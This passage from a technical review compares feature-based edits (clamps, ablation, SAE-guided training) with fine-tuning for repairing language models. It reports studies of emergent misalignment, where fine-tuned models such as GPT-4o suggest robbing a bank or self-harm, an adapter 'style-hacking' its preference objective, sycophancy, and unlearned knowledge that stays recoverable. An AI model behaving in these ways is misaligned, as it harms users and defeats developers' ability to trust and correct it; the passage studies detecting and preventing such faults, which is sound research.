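| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 4.2% | 22.8% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 4.8% | 36.9% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 52.3% | 73.3% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 7.3% | 43.4% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 2.1% | 32.9% | 55% |

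After RMU, Gemma could rarely produce an answer but recognised it far more often than chance, so RMU had clearly suppressed the behaviour without removing the knowledge. In Llama, RMU passed both question tests, with a multiple-choice score slightly below guessing. But the knowledge was still mostly there, since further training brought the score back to 70%. Learning from the training passages probably doesn't explain the whole 47-point rise, although a model with no knowledge of the concept would also learn something from them.

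Suslik and colleagues think part of the problem is that these methods edit the MLP layers but leave the token embeddings unchanged. These are the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and they also hold some knowledge, for example in the embedding of "Hogwarts". Removing the part that represents the concept from the embeddings of at most 174 tokens, without any other edit, lowered Llama's multiple-choice score from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding this step to RMU reduced the score after further training from 70% to 47%, and the best combination reduced it to 35%. That combination also lowered accuracy on similar subjects from 92.4% to 76.4%, so the model lost some knowledge of other fantasy novels along with Harry Potter.

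Writing a feature edit into the weights doesn't guarantee deletion either. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) made such edits without training the model. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of vectors stored in its output matrix, so an SAE trained on those outputs can also split the stored vectors into features. The researchers set the features for a concept to negative values, rebuilt the vectors, and wrote them back into the model.

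In Gemma 2 2B, this method, PISCES, cut accuracy on the concept to 14.3% of its original level, compared with 21.8% for RMU. It also preserved more knowledge of similar subjects (84.1% against 77.2%) and was harder to undo by further training. But the model had to answer these questions in its own words. In the 2026 study, Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it is designed to suppress what the model writes and did poorly on multiple-choice questions. Its features were selected by the words they promote, so PISCES may have removed the model's ability to state the answer more than its knowledge of it.

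Unlearning can also hide information that it doesn't directly target. In the small networks studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), one output weakened when researchers trained only the others, but stronger probes could still find its information inside the network. Recovery depended on which parts of the network the researchers allowed to change, so a report that knowledge is gone should state which parts the recovery test could change. The study doesn't establish that large language models behave the same way.

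We therefore can't claim in general that fine-tuning removes knowledge while feature edits only hide it. Fine-tuning's practical advantage is that the patch is stored in the weights. A company that serves its model itself can keep a clamp running, but one that publishes the model can't rely on a clamp, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the original model. They would have to undo a fine-tuning patch to get the original behaviour back, but that may not be hard. Farrell and colleagues note that other researchers recovered a significant part of the knowledge from a model treated with RMU, without training it further.

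Deleting the model's knowledge of gender would be the wrong way to fix the hiring fault anyway, because the model still needs that knowledge to answer medical questions.

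## Training that works through features

Clamping and ablation adjust features without training. Some researchers instead use features in training, which ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't do, hoping for fixes that work as well as fine-tuning and are easier to interpret. One approach is to freeze the model and train a small controller that selects which features to steer. Another is to fine-tune the weights as usual, but use features to limit what the model can learn.

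### A trained controller

Ferrao and colleagues, whose corrections are equivalent to LoRA updates that vary with the input, call their method Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). They used it to train Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards replies that people would prefer. The controller is a single-layer network, called an adapter, which reads the activation vector x at layer 12 and computes a number for every feature i:

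uᵢ = aᵢ · x + bᵢ

Training sets aᵢ and bᵢ. A soft threshold then turns uᵢ into a steering value:

vᵢ = sign(uᵢ) × max(0, |uᵢ| − τᵢ)

If the threshold τᵢ is 2, a uᵢ of 5 becomes 3, a uᵢ of −5 becomes −3, and anything between −2 and 2 becomes 0. The adapter can therefore raise a feature's activation, lower it or leave it unchanged. The code adds vᵢ to the activation, replaces any negative result with zero, decodes the features and adds the reconstruction error back, much as in an ordinary clamp.

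The training data consist of prompts that each have a preferred reply and a rejected one. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) − γ)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected replies, σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and β and γ are constants. The loss is small when the model finds the preferred reply more probable by a comfortable margin. This objective is called SimPO, and developers also use it for ordinary fine-tuning. Ferrao and colleagues add a penalty, α Σ|vᵢ|, which discourages the adapter from steering more features than it needs to. Only the adapter changes during training.

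| | Preference loss | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 6.99 | 30.1% | 55.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 50.3% | 61.4% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 42.0% | 56.1% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 6.09 | 33.9% | 61.0% | 75.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 58.2% | 59.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 43.7% | 62.1% | 0.0% |

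In the 9B model, training loss was a poor guide to overall performance. FSRL reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning and the highest truthfulness score, but the model could no longer solve any school mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares open-ended replies, its win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is hard to interpret. Ferrao and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B model themselves, and its mathematics score fell to 4.4%, even lower than with FSRL. For the 9B model, they used a version that SimPO's developers had already trained and published, so part of the gap at 9B may come from a better training recipe. The general knowledge scores are also strange, since the original 9B model gets 33.9% on MMLU in their tests and 75.5% in *Kernelized Activation Steering*. The tests probably depend a lot on how the model formats its answers, but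 formatting alone is unlikely to also explain a near-zero win rate.

Ferrao and colleagues offer two explanations. Features that matter for preferences may be entangled with features that matter for mathematics. SimPO also has no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, so the adapter may push some features to extreme values.

### What the controller learned

FSRL is meant mainly as a diagnostic tool, because it lets researchers see which features the training rewarded. Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to sort the features by their labels. Style features covered punctuation, lists and other formatting, while alignment features covered ethics, safety and honesty. In the 9B model, the adapter more than tripled the share of active features that were style features and cut the share that were alignment features by 54%.

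To find out whether these changes mattered, they switched off the adapter's edits to one group at a time and measured the loss again.

| Edits switched off | 2B: features | 2B: loss | 9B: features | 9B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.58 | 0 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 11,143 | 2.63 | 2,920 | 2.67 |
| Style | 15,391 | 5.12 | 1,889 | 3.21 |
| Both | 26,534 | 5.45 | 4,807 | 4.10 |

Per feature, the style edits mattered about 37 times as much as the alignment edits in the 2B model and nearly 6 times as much in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues call this style-hacking, since the adapter satisfied the training objective largely by changing how replies looked. This is a useful warning about the preference data, because a model fine-tuned on it might learn the same habit, and nobody would see it in the weights. But the steered and fine-tuned 9B models can't have learned quite the same thing,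 since only the steered one lost its mathematical ability.

More than half of the improvement came from features related to neither style nor alignment. With both of those groups switched off, the 9B model's loss was 4.10, still well below the 6.09 it had without steering.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not change the style features. In the 9B model, the mathematics score recovered from 0% to 18.6% and the win rate from 0.2% to 5.6%, both still far below the original model's. In the 2B model, the mathematics score fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. The researchers could tell roughly where the damage came from by reading the policy, but this did not give them a working model.

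Such a policy is only partly readable. The adapter steers an average of 58 features per token in the 9B model and 95 in the 2B model. At 58 features per token, a 300-token reply involves 17,400 separate edits. Some of the features it amplified most in the 2B model look like style, such as dashes and the beginnings of paragraphs. The 9B list includes French computing instructions, health statistics and software licences, and it is hard to see why any of these would improve a reply. The sorting is also approximate. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

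The record of edits also omits part of the policy, the rule that decides when to make them, which is stored in the adapter's weights. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers in each activation vector and the SAE has about 16,000 features, so the adapter has roughly 59 million weights. That is more than eight times as many as in Mahesh's LoRA patch, and none of them has a label. The record shows what the adapter did to a given token, and group averages show its general tendencies, but predicting what it will do on a new prompt requires running it.

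### Steering fewer features

The obvious remedy is to steer fewer features. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) train a policy that picks exactly one feature to amplify at each token, which keeps the record of steered features as short as possible. The gains are small. Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score rose from 52.1% to 55.4%, but most of that came from fixing badly formatted answers. When the model was forced to reply with one of the four letters, it scored 55.2% without steering and 55.6% with it.

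On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse, the score rose from 41.5% to 49.1%. Always amplifying the most active feature gave 48.0%, so training the choice of feature added about one point. Steering at several layers at once reached 87.1%. Cho and colleagues describe the 38-point difference as a trade-off for being able to attribute each change to a single feature.

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, found a better compromise, and it needs no trained policy at all. Their method, Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment, uses one SAE at an early layer to describe the prompt and another at a later layer to edit the reply. From pairs of preferred and rejected replies, they compute a table that links each early feature i to each late feature j:

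Aᵢⱼ = average of gᵢ × (pⱼ − rⱼ)

Here gᵢ is 1 if feature i is active on an unusually large share of the prompt's tokens and 0 otherwise. The terms pⱼ and rⱼ are the shares of tokens on which feature j is active in the preferred and rejected replies. A negative entry means that, for prompts with feature i, feature j tends to be active on a smaller share of tokens in the preferred reply than in the rejected one.

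For a new prompt, the method takes the 32 most frequent early features, adds up their rows of the table, and selects the 16 late features with the lowest totals. At each token, it lowers any of those 16 that are active by a fifth of the largest activation at that token, but never below zero. Unlike a clamp, it leaves inactive features unchanged.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes the weights on the same pairs. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates replies to open-ended questions, the method did about as well as DPO on the two Gemma models and worse on Qwen.

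| Model | Original | Turning down active features | Fine-tuning with DPO | Steering a fixed set of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.36 | 3.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 5.02 | 5.05 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.12 | 4.86 | 5.52 | 3.24 |

MMLU scores moved by less than one point in all three models. Steering the same features on every prompt made the replies worse, so the steering had to adapt to the prompt. Gemma 2 9B's AlpacaEval score fell from 21.1 to 20.0. Wedgwood and colleagues did only limited tuning of the DPO runs, and they started from models that they had fine-tuned on dialogues, whereas Ferrao and colleagues started from Google's finished chat models, which presumably have less room to improve. Wedgwood and colleagues did not report GSM8K, the test on which FSRL failed.

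The method's edits are much easier to follow than an FSRL policy because they come from a list of 16 features fixed for the whole reply. Wedgwood and colleagues had a language model label the 50 features the method most tends to turn down. The model put 34 of them in a category for managing a conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Very few of the 50 turned-down features were about formatting, which dominated FSRL's policy. Even so, both studies suggest that preference data reward the manner of a reply more than its content.

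Only one of the labels directly concerned safety. It described questions or statements about illegal or clearly harmful activities, and it was the second most strongly turned down. Turning it down could make the model less likely to write harmful text, or less likely to notice that a request is harmful. Wedgwood and colleagues did not run any safety tests, and the label alone is not enough to tell which effect occurred.

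### Ablating a concept during training

All these controllers must run whenever the model does. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) use features only during training. The finished model is an ordinary set of weights, which a company could publish.

Their main target was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task misbehaves much more broadly. A model trained to write code with security holes, for example, may recommend self-harm to someone who asks an unrelated question. Other researchers have traced this to features for certain personas. The usual remedy is to add training examples of good behaviour, but that requires the developer to know about the fault and have data showing the right behaviour.

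Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, or CAFT, has three steps:

1. Look for directions in the activations that represent concepts the model should not use for the task.
2. Fine-tune the original model on the unchanged data while projecting those directions out of its activations.
3. Run the finished model normally, without the projection.

It may seem surprising that the benefit survives the third step, when the directions come back. The reason lies in how training adjusts the weights. Let d be an unwanted direction of length 1 and let x′ = x − (x · d)d be the activations after projection. If a matrix W reads x′, plain gradient descent changes W by a multiple of

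g x′ᵀ

where g measures how the loss depends on W's output. Multiplying this change by d gives g(x′ · d), which is zero because x′ is at right angles to d. So training can't alter how W responds to the concept. The signals that pass back through the projection to earlier layers lose their component along d too, so those layers have no reason to write more of it. Practical optimisers and normalisation steps make this only approximately true, but the principle is that the model learns the task without learning to connect it to the concept.

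Casademunt and colleagues found the directions in two ways. First, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which ordinary fine-tuning changed the activations most. This requires fine-tuning the model once just to find out what went wrong. Second, they looked through SAE features. In both cases, a person read the texts that matched each direction and picked out the bad directions, such as those about violence, secrets or illegal activity.

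With PCA, the rate of misaligned replies fell 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. SAE features reduced misalignment less. The researchers checked that CAFT doesn't work simply by making the model learn less. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote the same amount of insecure code. Directions picked by a person worked better than random directions or the highest-ranked ones, which is good evidence that interpreting them was useful.

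CAFT also helped models ignore misleading cues. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but in every training example that pronoun also matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In another, it saw two multiple-choice questions and had to ignore one of them. The tests reversed the cues. After ordinary fine-tuning, models followed the cue in the pronoun task and in most versions of the multiple-choice task. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE features worked better than PCA on these tasks.

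It failed when the model had to distinguish questions about subject–verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers could not find features that separated the two. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) supports the idea that the choice of features matters. Blocking features related to artefacts in medical text while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT improved its predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

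The pronoun task resembles the hiring fault. A company that fine-tunes a model on its past hiring decisions could project out gender during training, so that the model doesn't learn any gender bias in those decisions. After training, the model could still use gender to answer a question about heart attacks. But CAFT restricts only what the training adds, so it isn't guaranteed to remove a bias the model already has. Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias in models that hadn't been fine-tuned on hiring decisions.

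When a developer has examples of good behaviour, Casademunt and colleagues expect them to work better than CAFT against emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that mixing carefully selected safety data into the training is currently the best prevention.

The type of edit also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a bad persona throughout full fine-tuning. Misaligned replies rose from about 24% to about 51%. The weights probably adapt to offset the constant push, and that adaptation remains when the push stops. Adding the bad persona during training can work for the same reason, because the weights then don't have to change to produce it. A projection leaves nothing to offset, because it removes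 whatever the model writes along the direction. The steering result comes from a single training run and needs repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that suppressing a bad feature during training is harmless.

### Penalising features instead

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) leave the unwanted features in place and penalise the model for strengthening them. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice, it showed emergent misalignment on 40% of other prompts. They then looked for SAE features whose activations had changed, and kept the 20 that made the original model misbehave when steered in one direction and improved the misaligned model when steered in the other.

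Next they trained the original model again, with an extra term in the loss:

λ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the activation of feature k, and zₖ⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The penalty applies only when the feature rises above its original level. For features that fall as the model becomes misaligned, the sign is reversed.

The penalty cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data. The models still gave the bad advice they were trained to give almost as often as they did without the penalty, and the share of incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. The same 20 features worked for all six kinds of data, although the researchers had found them using only the financial advice data. Penalising random features did not help.

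Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared the penalty with steering the finished model, which is the closest thing to a direct test of feature edits against feature-based training. The penalty gave a better trade-off between preventing misalignment and keeping the trained behaviour. It also outperformed three other defences, but the researchers did not test it against CAFT or added safety data.

When training continued for several passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this, but replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's did. When the researchers repeated their search, they found new features at the same layer that could produce misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept the rate of misalignment lower. The model had apparently learned to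 use other directions for the same purpose, a weakness that Casademunt and colleagues also anticipate for CAFT. A list of 20 named features therefore gives a misleading picture of what the model can still learn.

Some methods use an SAE in training without relying on labels. When developers train a model on preferences, they often penalise it for drifting away from the original. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and for Gemma's vocabulary and a text of 1,024 tokens, this means about 262 million numbers. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the most active SAE features instead. They average each feature's activation over the text and penalise

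(1/k) Σ (c̄ᵢ − c̄ᵢ⁰)²

where c̄ᵢ is the average in the model being trained, c̄ᵢ⁰ is the average in the original model, and k is the number of features compared. The original model's values can be computed once and stored. Win rates improved by up to 5 percentage points over other methods, at a computational cost 17.6% lower than that of a method with the full penalty. But the penalty treats a feature for honesty exactly like a feature for commas. The SAE serves as a compact summary of the activations here, and the finished model is no easier to interpret. *SAEPO* (2026) likewise uses a frozen SAE only to work out how much credit each token deserves during reinforcement learning.

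Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, try to keep the fine-tuned model interpretable. Fine-tuning the image model CLIP often makes it less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as artistic renditions of objects. It also changes the activations so much that an SAE trained on the original model no longer describes them. Morelli and colleagues add one penalty for changes that the SAE can't express and another for activating features that were inactive in the original model. The model can still strengthen or weaken the features it already uses. In one example, the original model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and the fine-tuned model gave more weight to a "pirate ship" feature while keeping the "schooner" feature active.

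| Fine-tuning method | Average accuracy on shifted images | Overlap with the original model's features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 0.19 |
| Simple penalty on changes to the activations | 64.5% | 0.67 |
| SAE penalty | 64.6% | 0.78 |

Almost all the gain in accuracy comes from restricting the changes, even without the SAE. Morelli and colleagues call the SAE's additional advantage marginal, though it was larger on a set of wildlife photographs that the original model handled badly. The overlap is higher with the SAE penalty, but the penalty optimises something close to overlap. A better test of interpretability would be whether someone can use the features to predict the new model's mistakes.

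### Stethoscopes and scalpels

In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE features could be used to filter the weight change from fine-tuning. They kept the part that lay along relevant features and discarded the rest. They concluded that SAEs are good for locating a skill in a model but bad for editing it.

Researchers trained a LoRA patch for Gemma 3 4B on 3,865 number theory problems. They divided each SAE feature's average activation on number theory by its average activation on other subjects. A layer's specificity score is the highest ratio among its features, and 14 of the model's 34 layers scored at least 4. The researchers then compared three ways of applying the patch.

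| Version of the model | Number theory | Algebra | Subjects significantly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.6% | 61.3% | – |
| Whole patch, all 34 layers | 30.0% | 58.1% | 0 of 7 |
| Patch projected onto SAE directions | 33.9% | 62.1% | 0 of 7 |
| Whole patch, 14 chosen layers | 39.4% | 67.0% | 5 of 7 |

Projecting the weight change onto SAE directions kept only 2.1% of its size, or 3.5% with a dictionary 16 times as large. Lei and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch, since SAE directions describe how the model represents information and a weight change describes how its computation changes. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives this view some support, reporting that the features of LoRA patches lie in a different subspace from those of the original model.

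The 97% loss may have a simpler explanation, though. Lei and colleagues describe these projections as rank 3. If that means they kept three directions per layer, the loss is roughly what chance would produce. Gemma 3 4B's activations have 2,560 dimensions, and projecting one side of a typical matrix onto three random directions would keep about √(3/2,560), or 3.4%, of its size. The loss would then be little evidence about SAEs in particular. The projected patch also scored higher than the whole patch in all seven subjects.

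The advantage of choosing layers over projecting is less certain than it looks in the table. Lei and colleagues tested each version against the original model. Applying their test to the 39.4% and 33.9% for number theory gives a z-score of about 1.9, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. For algebra, the difference is clearly significant.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the SAE. The whole patch did nothing useful when applied to every layer, so the comparison begins with a patch that either doesn't work or interferes with itself. Applying it to fewer layers might have helped however the researchers chose them. They did not try layers picked at random, but they did compare several other selections on number theory:

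| Layers that received the patch | Number of layers | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34 | 0.13 |
| Specificity of at least 3.5 | 17 | 2.33 |
| Specificity of at least 4 | 14 | 3.41 |
| Specificity of at least 4.5 | 11 | 0.73 |
| A block in the middle, chosen by hand | 11 | 2.59 |

The layers with the highest specificity did worst of all the partial selections, and a block from the middle of the model did much better. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.5 removed nearly all of the benefit, which should not have happened if the score measured how much a layer matters for number theory. Lei and colleagues explain that the higher threshold excluded three essential layers, but those three had lower scores than the layers that were kept.

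*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses SAE directions to set the starting point of a LoRA patch. Training can then freely adjust the patch around those directions. The stethoscope study does not rule out this approach.

The study covers one small model and mostly one subject. When Lei and colleagues targeted counting and probability instead, they saw only marginal effects, and a patch trained on a larger mixture of subjects had essentially no effect on number theory. The study also tested adding a skill, which may differ from repairing a fault. The patches did not combine, which is the most worrying result for a company with many fixes to maintain. When they applied the number theory patch and a patch for counting and probability together at full strength, accuracy on algebra fell from 61.3% to about 50%.

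## What can be read from a model after each kind of fix

If a company repairs a model several times over a year and the people who made the fixes then leave, their successors need to know what each fix did before they add another. Testing the model's answers may not tell them. What they can read from the model itself is very different after fine-tuning than after feature steering or ablation.

A feature edit can be recorded in one line. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' stronger refusal fix for Phi-3 Mini clamps feature 22373 in the sixth layer to 12. That description is enough to reproduce the edit exactly, whereas Mahesh's LoRA patch consists of 6.8 million unlabelled numbers.

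The short record describes only the intervention, though, and not its side effects. Clamping feature 22373 to 12 also cut the model's score in school mathematics by more than half, which the record doesn't show. The record is also useless without the right SAE, since 22373 is only a row number in that SAE's dictionary.

Developers with no record of the change could identify a feature edit more easily than a LoRA patch. They could run the same text through the original and edited models and subtract one set of activations from the other. Clamping feature i changes each token's vector at the edited layer by (a − zᵢ)dᵢ, where a is the clamped value, zᵢ is the feature's original activation on that token, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The differences at that layer therefore all lie along one line, and the developers could look for the feature whose direction matches it. A rank-8 LoRA patch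 can change a layer's output in eight directions, and developers usually patch many layers.

This advantage fades in later layers, because they turn the clamp's change along one direction into changes along many. To find out what happened there, researchers have to compare the clamped model with the original, a method called model diffing, just as they would after fine-tuning. Anthropic likens this to reviewing a new edition of an encyclopedia by reading only what changed. The changes in a model must first be translated into terms people can understand, and SAE features are one way to do that.

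### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

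To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's pretraining data. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the replies incoherent.

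The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned replies in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and the researchers could tell them apart from its activation on a single prompt.

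Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for sarcastic descriptions of what not to do. Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation that nobody could have read in the weights: GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning on wrong advice makes the characters more active because they make wrong advice more probable, so the model also takes on their other habits.

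The active features also differed between the fine-tuned models. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction, and they gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement instead. But no fine-tuned model behaved quite like the original model steered with any one feature. For example, steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods. Model diffing had found some of the main features behind each fine-tuned model's behaviour, but not how they combine.

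The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning, because it was clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment tests still detected nothing. Misaligned replies appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, so a developer who tested only the model's answers could have missed the problem in the data.

The researchers had an easier task than most auditors would, because they already knew about the fault, had prompts that brought it out and could grade the answers automatically. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. That is encouraging, but an auditor who didn't know what was wrong would have to recognise four suspicious labels in a list of a hundred.

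Fine-tuning also reversed the misalignment quickly. In a model trained on insecure code, 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though health advice has nothing to do with code. However, after longer training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed most of the broader misalignment but left some of the tendency to write insecure code.

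### Which features caused the reply?

The features that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that cause the fault. Steering with each feature in turn would settle the matter, but that is too expensive with two million of them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use a cheaper estimate to decide which features to test. For a feature with direction d, they compute

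δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

at each token of the prompt. Here a is the activation vector and ā is its average over many prompts, so the second bracket measures how much more of d is present than usual. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the model's reply, and the loss is low when the model finds that reply probable. The first part of the formula therefore measures how strongly each extra unit of d favours the reply. The product estimates how much the loss would rise if someone returned the component along d to its average level.

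Suppose one feature's activation is 6 units above average but has no effect on the reply, so its gradient is zero. Another's is only 2 units above average, but each unit lowers the loss by 0.3. The formula multiplies the change in activation by the effect per unit, so the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 0.6. Ranking by the change in activation alone would put the first on top. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also score each feature for a good reply to the same prompt and subtract that score, which removes features that merely keep the reply on topic.

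The method needs only the faulty model, so a company that had lost the unpatched version could still apply the method, as long as the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt.

Researchers tested a method of ranking a model's features on two faults. One model had learned broad misalignment from inaccurate health information, and they compared 35 pairs of its good and bad replies. The other sometimes agreed with users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they compared 148 pairs. In both cases, the method's top 100 features included more that could steer the fault up or down than 100 features chosen by change in activation.

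The same feature ranked first for both faults. Turning it up in models without these faults increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, because at least the first model had no misalignment to begin with.

This feature also shows what a one-line record leaves out. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments about policy and ideology, and the replies produced by steering with it as provocative and aggressive, often with violent rhetoric. Someone who read "feature ablated: political argument" in a company's log would probably expect the edit to affect answers about politics, not whether the model flatters its users.

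The estimate treats a feature's effect as linear, which is reasonable only if the gradient stays about the same between the feature's current level and its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore still check the highest-scoring features by steering.

### When the dictionary no longer fits

OpenAI's persona study uses features learned before fine-tuning to describe the fine-tuned models, which works only if the features still mean roughly the same thing afterwards. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) examined how much an SAE's readings change. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and ran the same test examples through each model before and after. The table compares the before-and-after cosine similarity of the activation vectors with that of the feature activations from a public SAE with 262,144 features.

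| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: SAE features | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations barely seem to change, while the features change a great deal. This is partly because cosine similarity can make a sizeable change in the activations look small. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the length of the difference between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 28%, of the length of either one. That isn't negligible, since Louapre got the Eiffel Tower into a model's replies by adding a vector about half as long as the activation.

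The SAEs in this study can also exaggerate a small change, because they set any feature activation below a learned threshold to zero. If the threshold is 2 and the encoder's value drops from 2.1 to 1.9, the feature's activation drops from 2.1 to 0. Chopra regards the divergence as evidence of hidden changes in meaning, since the SAE stayed the same throughout. But without a control that shifts the activations by the same amount in random directions, we can't tell how much of the divergence is specific to fine-tuning.

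Chopra also looked at which features switched on or off when the activations moved along the main directions of change. At layer 22, four of the ten features listed for the inference task and five of the twenty for the mathematics task had labels about code, although neither task involves code. This could mean that fine-tuning has its own off-target effects on features, but these counts are small.

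Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, changed more features in the early layer (30) than in the late one (10). These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Chopra listed the top ten features for each unusual direction. They show only that three directions passed a statistical cut-off at the early layer and one at the late layer.

An SAE can misdescribe a patched model in two main ways. Its encoder may read a feature as active when the concept is absent, or miss it when the concept is present. The patch may also use a direction that the dictionary doesn't contain. The change then ends up in the reconstruction error and won't appear in any list of features. Both problems matter more for some edits than for others. Adding a feature's direction doesn't involve the encoder, which may be why OpenAI's features could steer many different fine-tuned models.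 Clamps, ablations and conditional triggers depend on the encoder's readings, which changed in Chopra's experiment.

A clamp's effect can change without anyone editing the clamp. Suppose a feature's usual activation is 2, and a developer clamps it to 5, which adds 3 units. If a later patch raises the usual activation to 6, the same clamp subtracts 1 unit and weakens the feature it was supposed to strengthen, even though the log entry, "clamp to 5", is still correct.

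How often this happens probably depends on the amount of training. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got clear effects when they steered chat models with SAEs trained on base models, so a dictionary can still work well enough for steering after quite extensive training. But Morelli and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP left little overlap with the original model's features.

The obvious solution is to retrain the SAE on the patched model, but that takes substantial work. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 16,384 features has about 117 million weights, 17 times as many as Mahesh's LoRA patch. Training it also requires running the language model over a large body of text to collect activations. The new features then have to be matched to the old ones before the old clamps work again, because feature 4,000 in the old dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in the new one,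 or to nothing.

New features also need new labels. If a language model could label a feature for one cent, labelling a dictionary of 262,144 features would cost about $2,600 per layer. That is affordable once, but less so after each of thirty patches. Training the new SAE from the old one's weights should shorten training and keep most features at the same index, although any feature could still change enough that its old label no longer fits.

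Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing models after longer fine-tuning may require a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary from the activations of both the original and fine-tuned models. This makes it easier to find features that are active in only one model, without having to match two dictionaries. But the company needs a new crosscoder for every pair of models it wants to compare.

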